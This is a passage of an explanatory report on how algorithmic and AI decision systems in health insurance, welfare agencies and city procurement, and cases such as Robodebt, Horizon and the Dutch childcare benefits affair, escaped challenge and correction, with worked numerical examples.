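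CMS soon found problems elsewhere. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. EFF's Cohen (2026) describes widespread delays and denials in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, though EFF is also a critic of the pilot.

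The first study of the pilot's effects, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, was published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2026. It compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 per cent relative to earlier levels, and the other services under review by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't yet require approval, which strengthens the case that the pilot caused the fall. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may also be care that doctors stopped requesting, which a count of refusals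 would not include.

### The case for targets

Medicare pays for some unnecessary care. For decades, some nursing homes kept patients as long as possible because each day brought in money, and sometimes billed for care that patients didn't need or never received. Many patients would also rather recover at home, where they have a lower risk of infection. In a 2022 paper, executives at Optum, which owned naviHealth, reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20 per cent per episode of care, but a saving doesn't show that patients recovered equally well.

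CMS had stronger reason to examine spending on skin substitutes. Their average cost to Medicare rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in spending largely to higher prices, which a reviewer can't reduce by checking whether a patient qualifies, so more refusals may not be the best remedy.

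Targets can also make decisions more consistent. Brian Moore, a physician who fought naviHealth's denials on behalf of hospital patients, complained about how much medical decisions varied. If one case manager's patients routinely stay much longer than similar patients elsewhere, a supervisor has good reason to ask why. The case manager may have sicker patients, or she may be approving nearly everything.

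Slow reviews can harm patients too. Cigna argues that many requests for advance approval are urgent, and a doctor who spends an hour on one file may delay treatment for someone else. WISeR's backlogs suggest that such delays can occur when reviewers fall behind. A limit on waiting times would address these delays without requiring anyone to agree with a prediction, provided the organisation hired enough reviewers to meet it.

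Day herself supported rules to control waste. Early in her time at Cigna, she noticed that some doctors were prescribing expensive antibody infusions to patients who did not medically need them, so she wrote a policy, based on scientific evidence, on when Cigna should pay. She says the policy saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options. It gave reviewers a common standard for the treatment without limiting how long they could spend on a patient's file.

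## Who decides what can be questioned before a case arises?

Debby Day's policy on antibody infusions set in advance which Cigna patients qualified for the treatment. Patients whom Cigna refused under the policy could argue that they met its conditions, but the doctors who heard their appeals would presumably apply the same policy. Scoring software involves many such choices, and an organisation makes most of them before it scores anybody.

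### What an appeal takes for granted

Dana's agency wants to find fraud, but a model can only learn from past cases with a recorded result. Suppose the agency's closest record is a list of claims it later found were overpaid. Some of those claimants lied, and others forgot to report a pay rise. A model trained on this list predicts overpayments, even if its output is labelled a fraud score. Dana can appeal on the ground that her income was recorded incorrectly, but the appeal form has no place for her to argue that the score measures overpayment rather than fraud.

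The choice of data works similarly. The agency may use payroll records because employers already send them every month. Someone who works for four employers has more entries in those records than someone with one permanent job, so there are more chances of a mistake. Dana can have her duplicate entry removed, but she can't appeal against the decision to use payroll records.

The stated purpose determines what the agency looks for. The same comparison of income and benefits could also find people the agency underpays, but an agency looking for fraud has no reason to use it that way. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed a researcher at an American public agency who had objected to such choices for years. In the researcher's experience, agencies picked outcomes that mattered to themselves and not to the people they served: "This seems to be all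 about us–what works for us."

### Doubling the number of flags

Suppose Dana's agency holds back the next payment of anyone who scores above 80 until they bring in their payslips. The agency's rules allow this, and the hold affects 2,000 people a month. Management then lowers the threshold to 70. These figures are invented.

| Score | People flagged | Undeclared income found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
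| Above 80 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 71 to 80 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Total above 70 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The number of people flagged doubles, while the number of cases of undeclared income rises by a quarter. A claimant who has declared all her income might score 74. Her payroll data are accurate and the software has calculated her score correctly, but the agency holds her payment because the score is above 70. The payment resumes once she produces her payslips, but by then she may be late with the rent. If she appeals against the hold, she will lose because the agency followed its rule. She could ask a court to strike down the rule, as the South African campaigners did, but that requires lawyers and takes years. Meanwhile, the agency can hold payments to 1,800 more innocent people a month without any increase in its reversal rate.

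Whoever moved the threshold also decided how much these delays matter. Let *p* be the share of people in a score band who have undeclared income, *B* the benefit of finding one of them, and *H* the harm of holding up one person who has none. Extending the hold to that band does more good than harm only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

In the band from 71 to 80, *p* is 0.1, so *B* has to be more than nine times *H*, compared with only one and a half times *H* for the group above 80. Management may have considered this and decided that the lower threshold was worth it, or it may have needed 1,000 cases a month to meet a target, and the claimant's log would be the same in either case.

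The threshold affects the reviewers too. If each check takes half an hour, the agency needs about six more full-time caseworkers to do 2,000 more checks. If it doesn't hire them, its existing staff have half as long for each case.

The agency has to set a threshold, and keeping it at 80 would leave 200 cases a month undiscovered. But if claimants and caseworkers have no way to get the threshold discussed, the agency has kept it off the agenda in Bachrach and Baratz's sense.

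### From the caseworker to the system designer

In a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were taking discretion away from the frontline workers whom Lipsky had studied. In large Dutch agencies that handled matters such as student grants and traffic fines, officials had once read each file and decided, but later they followed steps on a screen. In what Bovens and Zouridis called a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases by itself, and discretion passes to the people who design the system and turn the law into code. The designers of South Africa's bank check, for instance, decided for every applicant at once that a deposit could count as income.

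More recent Dutch evidence supports part of the claim. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 practitioners who worked on public-sector algorithms, ten of them in social security. Developers played the largest part in most tasks, while citizens were absent at every stage. Some developers also advised on questions outside their training, such as which facts about a person should count as signs of fraud. Policy-makers often relied on developers because they couldn't interpret a system's limitations themselves.

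However, the earlier research that Dankloff and colleagues cite describes discretion moving to developers from regulators, who are supposed to settle questions of value, whereas Bovens and Zouridis described it moving from frontline staff. Both shifts could happen in the same agency, but the remedies differ. Policy-makers could take back decisions they had left to developers without giving caseworkers any more say. The developers in the Dutch interviews also often lacked guidance, so they may have gained some of their power because nobody else would decide.

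Bovens and Zouridis were describing routine decisions that software could make alone, and their claim fits less well where software only gives advice. Allegheny's call workers overrode a third of the mandatory flags they saw, and Pennsylvania's judges almost completely ignored their tool. These cases limit how far the argument extends without refuting it.

Superiors can also overrule a tool's designers. Kawakami and colleagues found 19 American agencies that had used or considered AI, and three agreed to take part. They interviewed 16 people: six agency leaders, six researchers and developers, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. One leader recalled a finished tool for scoring reports of possible child maltreatment that the agency never used because a director opposed it. The director, who came from a minority group and had been a teenage parent, had once been called into child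 services and doubted that the tool would have helped. The leader thought the director had misunderstood, because the tool would have rated the family as extremely low risk.

Frontline staff who took part said they had no such influence over what the model predicted or whether workers could use discretion when applying it. Leaders and developers talked about having to "convince" them, and often attributed their resistance to a lack of technical knowledge or a fear of losing their jobs. One worker raised a more practical objection, that the tool depended on consistent data and that people who said it was easy to push a button didn't understand who would have to enter and check all that data.

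Agencies asked frontline workers to try out tools before introducing them. According to one worker, colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it. They may have been short of time, unsure what the developers wanted to know, or afraid of insulting the developers. After such a trial, an agency could have a record that it had consulted its staff and that nobody had objected. However, this is the view of very few people, whom the researchers reached through a contact at a single agency.

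Some leaders and developers said that lawyers had advised them not to build a new tool because it might produce information that could be used against the agency in court. Frontline workers also worried about how such information could be used. One expected a lawyer to cite a favourable score as grounds for sending a child home, even though the workers knew of violence or drug use there. A family might well see this as a legitimate way to contest the agency's judgement. If the agency decides not to produce a score, neither the family nor the agency can use one.

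### What a purchase settles

Many public bodies buy their software, so companies make some of the choices. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversaw such purchases in seven American cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves.

In a full procurement, a city publishes its requirements, employees score the proposals, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. The cities had to sign before they could use the system, so they discovered some problems only afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and then found that the contract entitled it to five support calls.

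Many purchases skip most of these steps. If a tool costs less than a set amount, an employee can often buy it with a government card, without competing bids or a negotiated contract. In one city, the IT department often learned of cheaper purchases only after colleagues had made them. Spending limits direct scrutiny to expensive purchases, which is sensible for office supplies, but the price of software is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Palantir, for example, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.

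A city may also acquire AI without deciding to, because vendors add AI features to software it already uses. Employees in several cities struggled to switch such features off. Similarly, if the threshold of 80 was the software's default setting, perhaps nobody at Dana's agency chose it.

Vendors often refused to disclose how accurate their systems were for different groups of people, or called the information proprietary. Kawakami and colleagues describe a city that used software to assess the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured investment in wealthy neighbourhoods, and the city asked for an explanation, but the vendor said it couldn't share one. A resident who complained about potholes in a poorer street probably wouldn't have got an explanation either. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to test software, but a vendor could refuse this too if the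 city's contract didn't provide access to the model. A vendor may also deny in court that it is responsible for the decision.

A city can demand more in the contract, but an official in the same study feared that vendors would then sell to less demanding customers. Some cities nevertheless refuse to buy. An IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she rejected the product. Reviewers in other cities asked similar questions but had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

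Authority alone would not have solved every problem. A privacy specialist asked vendors for a statistic that shows how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but couldn't tell whether the answers were good. The study includes no vendors, who might have had legitimate trade secrets to protect. It also overrepresents large cities, and smaller cities probably have fewer experts and even less bargaining power.

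### Interpreting predictions for managers

After an organisation buys software, someone may still have to explain its output to the managers who act on it. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had to translate its predictions for police managers, although they couldn't see how the algorithm had produced them. At first the officers passed the predictions on, but over time they began to interpret them, then to select among them, and eventually they replaced them with their own judgement.

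These officers had neither designed the system nor taken over street officers' work, so they don't fit easily into either side of Bovens and Zouridis's contrast. Their influence may have improved the results, since an experienced officer might recognise an implausible prediction, but it also made the source of a decision harder to trace. If an officer replaced one street on the list of predicted burglaries with another where he expected trouble, a resident of the second street who asked why the police kept stopping him could receive an accurate account of the algorithm that did not explain the stops.

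*Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports a similar shift within one large public institution, based on 30 interviews with managers and analysts. Using AI created tension between operational managers and analysts who served the whole organisation. In-house "hybrid" analysts, whose expertise was not only technical, gained influence. Both studies suggest that people who can explain a system to managers can gain power by doing so, even if they have no formal authority over it.

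### Objecting before launch

Some technology companies employ people to look for ethical problems before a product reaches users. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at such companies, and attended about 40 hours of industry talks and other events.

The ethics staff's colleagues were generally friendly, and many were happy to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes before a launch. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the deadline. At one company that depended on keeping users engaged, an intern's team had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence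 that strong. NaviHealth's nurses had a similar burden when they had to show why a patient differed from the prediction.

An ethics worker deciding whether to object faces much the same trade-off as a reviewer deciding whether to override. The worker risks a penalty, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. One interviewee had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem surfaced around a launch. Another said that arguing loudly for slowing down was "a risky thing to do". Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves.

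To reduce the risk, some interviewees presented their concerns as ways to improve the product. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. This approach can get a model corrected, but it is less useful when the feature should not use AI, as several interviewees had found in particular cases.

A director who did not work on ethics told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because every launch already went through a review. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. A few interviewees worked at companies with stronger procedures, where every product began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly approved of these procedures, which made raising a problem depend less on one person's courage.

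The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out those with the most to lose. The sample also covers technology companies rather than public agencies. But some companies like these sell software to agencies, and the city employee who reviews the purchase may never hear about an objection that failed inside the company.

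### When an AI agent needs approval

An AI agent is software that can carry out a series of steps, such as searching databases and sending letters. It makes some of the choices as it works, whereas a scoring tool applies choices that people made earlier. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies could supervise such agents. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies, all recruited through a course on AI that one of them coordinated. The interviews covered how the agencies already oversaw digital projects, so they offer no evidence of how AI agents perform in practice.

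Units responsible for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity had considerable power in these agencies and could veto projects. Project teams consulted them at particular moments, such as when they wanted to use a new kind of data. After approval, oversight largely stopped. Some officials described "self-censorship", in which a team reduced a project's scope before the unit saw it. As in Bovens's account of accountability, the possibility of consequences was enough to change what people did. A team might abandon either an intrusive data search or a useful one this way, and nobody outside the team would have a decision to contest.

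Approving each choice individually works poorly for an agent. Suppose Dana's agency gives an agent the 4,000 flagged claims, and the agent chooses five records to consult for each claim, making 20,000 choices a month. If an employee spent a minute approving each choice, the work would take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged per denial, it would take less than seven hours, but the approvals would mean very little.

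Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents would have to do much of the supervision themselves, with some central oversight. A caseworker is more likely to notice a strange choice of records than a data protection officer who approved the project a year earlier. But the officials said that staff outside the digital units generally had few technical skills and were already busy. The software could also influence the judgement of the staff supervising it.

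Spreading the work across departments creates another difficulty, which Dankloff and colleagues call "the problem of many hands". The agent might take Dana's address from an outdated city register, send the request for payslips there, and hold her payment when she doesn't reply. The IT department approved the agent, the registry approved access to its data, and the benefits office approved the letter. Each can say that its part worked as agreed. If Dana appeals, the benefits office can release her money, but it can't correct the register or stop the agent from relying on it. She may not find a rule to challenge either, because the agent might consult different records for the next claimant.

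Several German officials had better experiences with groups that crossed these boundaries, such as steering teams that included project staff and the people responsible for compliance. A group like that could deal with Dana's address and the agent together if it had authority to change both. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

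## Why did internal warnings and lost appeals fail to stop faulty systems?

Faults can survive because nobody has authority over the whole system. But in Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, organisations kept faulty systems running for years even though officials and executives who could have acted had written warnings. Public inquiries later obtained internal emails and legal advice, so we know more about who knew what in these cases than about most algorithmic decisions.

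### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for benefit overpayments dating as far back as 2010. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, compared the income people had declared with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further information, DHS divided the annual total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

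Suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. (The real rates were more complicated.) A student has no earnings for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars each. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much would be entitled to only

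500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars.

DHS would conclude that it had overpaid her by 450 dollars 13 times, and would demand 5,850 dollars. She owes nothing.

| Earnings per fortnight | Fortnights on benefit | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 all year | 26 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 0 while on benefit, then 2,000 in work | 13 | 0 | 5,850 |
| 0 and 400 alternately, all year | 26 | 1,950 | 1,300 |

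In the last row, averaging understates what the person owes, so some errors favour the recipient. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients' earnings vary. Students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

DHS already had the student's declarations that she earned nothing while she was on benefit. The tax record doesn't contradict them, because an annual total doesn't show when she earned the money. But DHS's later legal advice seems to have been based on the idea that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The inquiry, as quoted by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, called this "an extraordinary assumption". To disprove the assumption, people had to find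 payslips that could be six years old.

### Legal advice that stayed in one department

DHS officials set out the main features of the scheme in June 2014 without mentioning the law as an obstacle. In October they told the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy. DSS sought legal advice and was told in November, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the inquiry found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that, also in 2014, an assistant director at DHS expressed reservations about proposing the scheme without testing it.

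The Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015. A sealed chapter of the inquiry's report criticised him for not making "obvious" inquiries about why it needed no change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated Morrison and five others referred by the inquiry. It concluded that he had been entitled to rely on his officials' advice, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that condemned the conclusion. Ministers have to rely on officials for most legal questions, but if doing so is a good defence, a minister who suspects a problem has little reason to ask about it.

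Officials stood to lose the savings they had promised. The preface to the Robodebt inquiry's report criticised how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", as cited in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA for its staff. Once DHS had collected money, admitting the fault would also mean paying it back.

The warnings continued after the launch. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and DSS never asked for the final version. The Royal Commission recommended that the department either finalise draft advice within three months or record why it hadn't. But in early 2017 a DSS lawyer had advised that DHS could use averaging as a last resort, so a manager who wanted to continue had an opinion to cite.

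### Two hundred lost appeals and ten thousand debts

People could appeal against their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and other members reached similar conclusions. DHS cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but "felt free to reject the reasoning" when it dealt with everyone else, the inquiry found. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes this finding and explains that the departments kept the cases out of public view by not appealing. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier rulings, but an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, along with anything the tribunal said about Robodebt.

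A first-tier ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, so DHS had no strict duty to treat it as a precedent. An agency that thinks a tribunal has misread the law can properly appeal to seek a more authoritative ruling. DHS neither appealed nor changed its method.

An agency can do better financially by accepting defeat in every tribunal case than by asking a higher body whether its method is lawful. Suppose it raises 10,000 debts of $2,000 each by the same unlawful method, and 200 people go to a tribunal and win. If the agency accepts these defeats, it loses $400,000 and keeps $19.6 million. If it appeals against one ruling and loses in public, the whole $20 million is at risk.

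Not everyone at DHS may have made this calculation. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry she hadn't read Carney's ruling or the 2014 legal advice. She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per employee, although most of them presumably had other work. A monthly count would have shown the pattern without anyone reading every decision, if the staff who processed each result had recorded whether the tribunal rejected averaging. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and setting up a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention.

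The government finally conceded in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for a single claimant, Deanna Amato. Two months earlier, its own Solicitor-General had advised that it could not defend the scheme. In November it also announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, and lawyers filed a class action. DHS had wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. Amato's case raised much the same argument as the tribunal cases, but the court's answer was public and the government couldn't confine it to one debt.

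### Horizon and money that was never missing

Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, who are contractors rather than employees of the state-owned Post Office. From about September 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have at the end of each four- or five-week period. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the difference.

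Suppose a branch starts with 10,000 pounds in cash. One customer deposits 4,000 and others withdraw 6,000, so the till should hold 8,000. If a software fault records the deposit twice, Horizon calculates that the till should hold 12,000. The subpostmaster correctly counts 8,000, and Horizon shows a shortfall of 4,000 pounds. She might pay it from her savings, or the Post Office might prosecute her for theft.

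The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), from the first volume of its final report, sets out what its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found about who knew that Horizon could show losses that weren't real. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the launch. Though many Post Office witnesses were very reluctant to accept it, he was satisfied that a number of Post Office staff, some of them senior, either knew or should have known. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", and brought prosecutions that relied on that data from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands liable for losses.

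The finding that people knew is much firmer than any account of what each of them knew, because neither Williams nor the police have finished their work. Williams has promised the supporting evidence in later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), he wrote in July that five volumes remained and that he was still some months from finishing. He had sent warning letters to the people he intended to criticise in volumes 2 and 3, who may reply before he publishes. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are focusing on 15 suspects and haven't yet submitted their files for charging decisions.

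### Who could open the error records

A subpostmaster could see her own branch's recent transactions. Fujitsu held a fuller audit record of every branch, and charged the Post Office for some requests to see it. Fujitsu's support staff also kept logs of faults, where an engineer could find that several branches had the same problem. The subpostmaster couldn't search these logs, although they were the best evidence that her loss wasn't real. Fujitsu staff could also change her branch's records remotely, and she couldn't see whether they had.

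The criminal courts made this gap worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. This is sensible for most records, since proving that every till and cash machine was reliable would make trials much longer. But to challenge the presumption, a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's fault logs and had to know enough to ask for them.

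The presumption also directs attention to whether a system usually works, when the court needs to know what caused a particular shortfall. Experts for both sides later agreed that Horizon had become "relatively robust", and that it had produced over three million sets of monthly accounts. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one set in 1,000, and theft creates a real one in another set in 1,000. Horizon would then have caused 3,000 shortfalls and thieves another 3,000. Although 99.9 per cent of accounts would contain no false shortfall, a subpostmaster with missing money would be as likely to be innocent as guilty. (These rates are invented, and real shortfalls also came from honest mistakes at the counter.)

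About 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, eventually sued together. By June 2019 the two sides had spent more than 26 million pounds on lawyers and experts, although the quantified damages came to about 18 million. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, records that the claimants' expert asked for documents in July 2018 and the Post Office disputed their relevance, but the Post Office's own expert relied on documents of the same kind during the trial. Fraser also noted that the Post Office could only get faults corrected if it knew about them, which made Fujitsu's openness particularly important.

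Fraser found for the claimants in December 2019. He described the Post Office's attitude as "simple institutional obstinacy" and said it had persisted even after the Post Office's own expert agreed there were numerous bugs, as Computer Weekly reported. He compared it to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also referred the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was concerned about evidence Fujitsu witnesses had given in earlier cases, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).

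### A warning the Post Office half followed

The Post Office did change course in 2013. That July, Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm that handled its prosecutions, advised that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without telling the courts about bugs he knew of. Clarke thought the Post Office had therefore breached its duties to defendants. He wrote again in August, after hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes of a weekly meeting about Horizon problems.

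The Post Office stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon that autumn, but people with existing convictions, who could have used Clarke's advice to appeal, did not see it until 2020. Stopping new cases was fairly easy and required no explanation. Reopening old ones would have meant admitting that innocent people might have gone to prison, and inviting claims from anyone who had repaid a shortfall. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about 1.73 billion pounds to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Managers in 2013 could hardly have predicted that figure, but they knew how long the prosecutions had gone on.

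Some managers may have believed that the bugs were rare and the convictions safe. After more than a decade of prosecutions, they would also have had strong reasons to want to believe it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration paid working parents most of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to help find incorrect applications. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It then gave new applications a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to an employee for checking. For several years one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* adds that the employees weren't told why an application had received a high score.

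A separate rule determined how much a parent had to repay. Suppose a year of childcare costs 11,000 euros and the benefit should cover ten elevenths of that, or 10,000. The mother can prove that she paid the childminder 10,900 euros, but not the last 100. In proportion, she is entitled to about 9,909 euros and should pay back 91. The benefits office would instead have treated her as entitled to nothing and demanded the full 10,000.

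The model affected which parents were checked, and a biased one could send far more immigrant parents into this process. But even a perfectly accurate model would have ruined families under that recovery rule. If it had correctly identified 300 parents who were each 100 euros short, they would have had to repay three million euros in total instead of about 27,000.

The case that brought the affair to light, which officials called CAF 11 or Hawaii, started with an anti-fraud team rather than the model. In 2014 the team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The office stopped benefits for roughly 300 families who used the agency, then asked the parents for documents. Many parents waited far longer than the law allowed for a decision on their objections. Without the benefit, they often couldn't pay for childcare in the meantime and might lose their jobs before anyone read their evidence.

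Outside review gave Dutch parents little help for a long time, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents who challenged the amount they owed therefore mostly lost, whereas Australian claimants won appeals that changed nothing for others. The Council did rule in March 2017 that the office had not followed the law when it stopped payments in the Hawaii case, but this was a narrower point.

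### What happened to the Palmen memo

Managers at the benefits office had already asked for an internal opinion. In mid-November 2016, one of them asked Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist there, to coordinate the case, the state secretary told the MP Pieter Omtzigt (Omtzigt and Van Huffelen, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financien*). Days after the court ruling, Palmen wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly. She recommended that it change course completely and offer the parents compensation.

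At least ten officials received her memo in 2017, and the office's management team discussed it, but they didn't compensate the parents. They apparently didn't discuss the memo with the head of the Tax Administration either, because they preferred to wait for an inquiry by the National Ombudsman. That August the Ombudsman also recommended compensation, but the parents got none for another two years.

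The memo reappeared in June 2019, when officials were preparing for difficult questions. They kept to-do lists but no minutes of that month's discussions, according to an answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In July the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made a freedom-of-information request for memos and advice to the state secretary about the anti-fraud cases. The accountancy firm PwC quotes the request in its later reconstruction of these events for the finance ministry. The reply to RTL didn't include the memo. Palmen had written it for managers several levels below the state secretary, so officials may have been literally correct to leave it out. Because the warning had not been passed up to him, a search for what he had received could easily miss it.

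Government auditors saw the memo in March 2020 but considered it outside the scope of their report. They told PwC that it added nothing new about when senior officials and ministers had learned of the problems. Parliament received it only in October 2020, after Omtzigt asked for it. The state secretary later agreed in an answer to the Tweede Kamer that following Palmen's advice would have prevented much misery.

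Pressure from the parents' lawyer, journalists and two persistent MPs eventually led to a parliamentary inquiry, and the government resigned in January 2021. In December 2024, Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

The benefits office stood to lose money by following her advice in 2017. The government expected the office's fraud work to pay for itself through the money it recovered. The office could have compensated the small group in the Hawaii case, but other investigations had used similar methods, and paying one group might have encouraged thousands of other parents to claim.

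### How bad news changes on its way up

In a 2000 article, *Organizational Silence*, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that some organisations systematically teach employees to keep quiet. Managers who fear criticism, or believe they know best, centralise decisions and offer few ways to disagree. Employees learn that speaking up is risky or pointless, and managers take their silence as agreement. In a small 2003 interview study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin found that 34 of 40 employees had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss, often because of a common fear, that of looking like a troublemaker.

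The theory fits some of the evidence from Robodebt. Macdonald reports that several public servants told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and that some left the public service. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a process for managers to review and respond to it. But "silence" is a poor description of the lawyers, who wrote that averaging was unlawful. Palmen and Clarke also wrote down what was wrong, and supervisors at naviHealth received written complaints from staff.

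Research on how people filter what they report is more useful for explaining what happened next. In 1970 experiments, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were less willing to pass on bad news than good, even when they weren't responsible for the bad news. They called this the MUM effect. William Read's earlier study of 52 pairs of managers and their bosses found that the managers who most wanted promotion tended to report their problems less accurately, though this tendency was weaker when they trusted their boss.

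A little filtering at each level can stop most warnings. If a warning has to pass through four managers and each has a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it has a 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, chance of reaching the top. With three independent warnings, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 56 per cent. But in the Hawaii case, the parents' objections, the court ruling and Palmen's memo all came to the same office. If that office's managers decide not to tell anyone above them, sending them another warning won't help.

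Warnings were also filtered between departments and companies, not only by managers within a single hierarchy. In Australia, the legal advice had to pass from one department to another, and DHS had decided to develop its proposal alone. At the Post Office, much of the bad news had to come from Fujitsu, a supplier with a valuable contract to protect. A manager who encourages her own staff to report problems may still hear nothing from a contractor whose fault logs she can't routinely see.

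Filtering also can't fully explain the inaction, because some warnings reached people who could act on them. DSS knew in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, and the Post Office understood Clarke's advice well enough to stop prosecuting. At that stage, the consequences of acting seem to explain more than any failure to communicate. These consequences usually get worse over time. If DSS had stopped Robodebt before it began, it would have lost only a forecast saving, but by 2018 it would have had to repay hundreds of thousands of people and explain why it had ignored the first advice.

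### A warning that worked in Amsterdam

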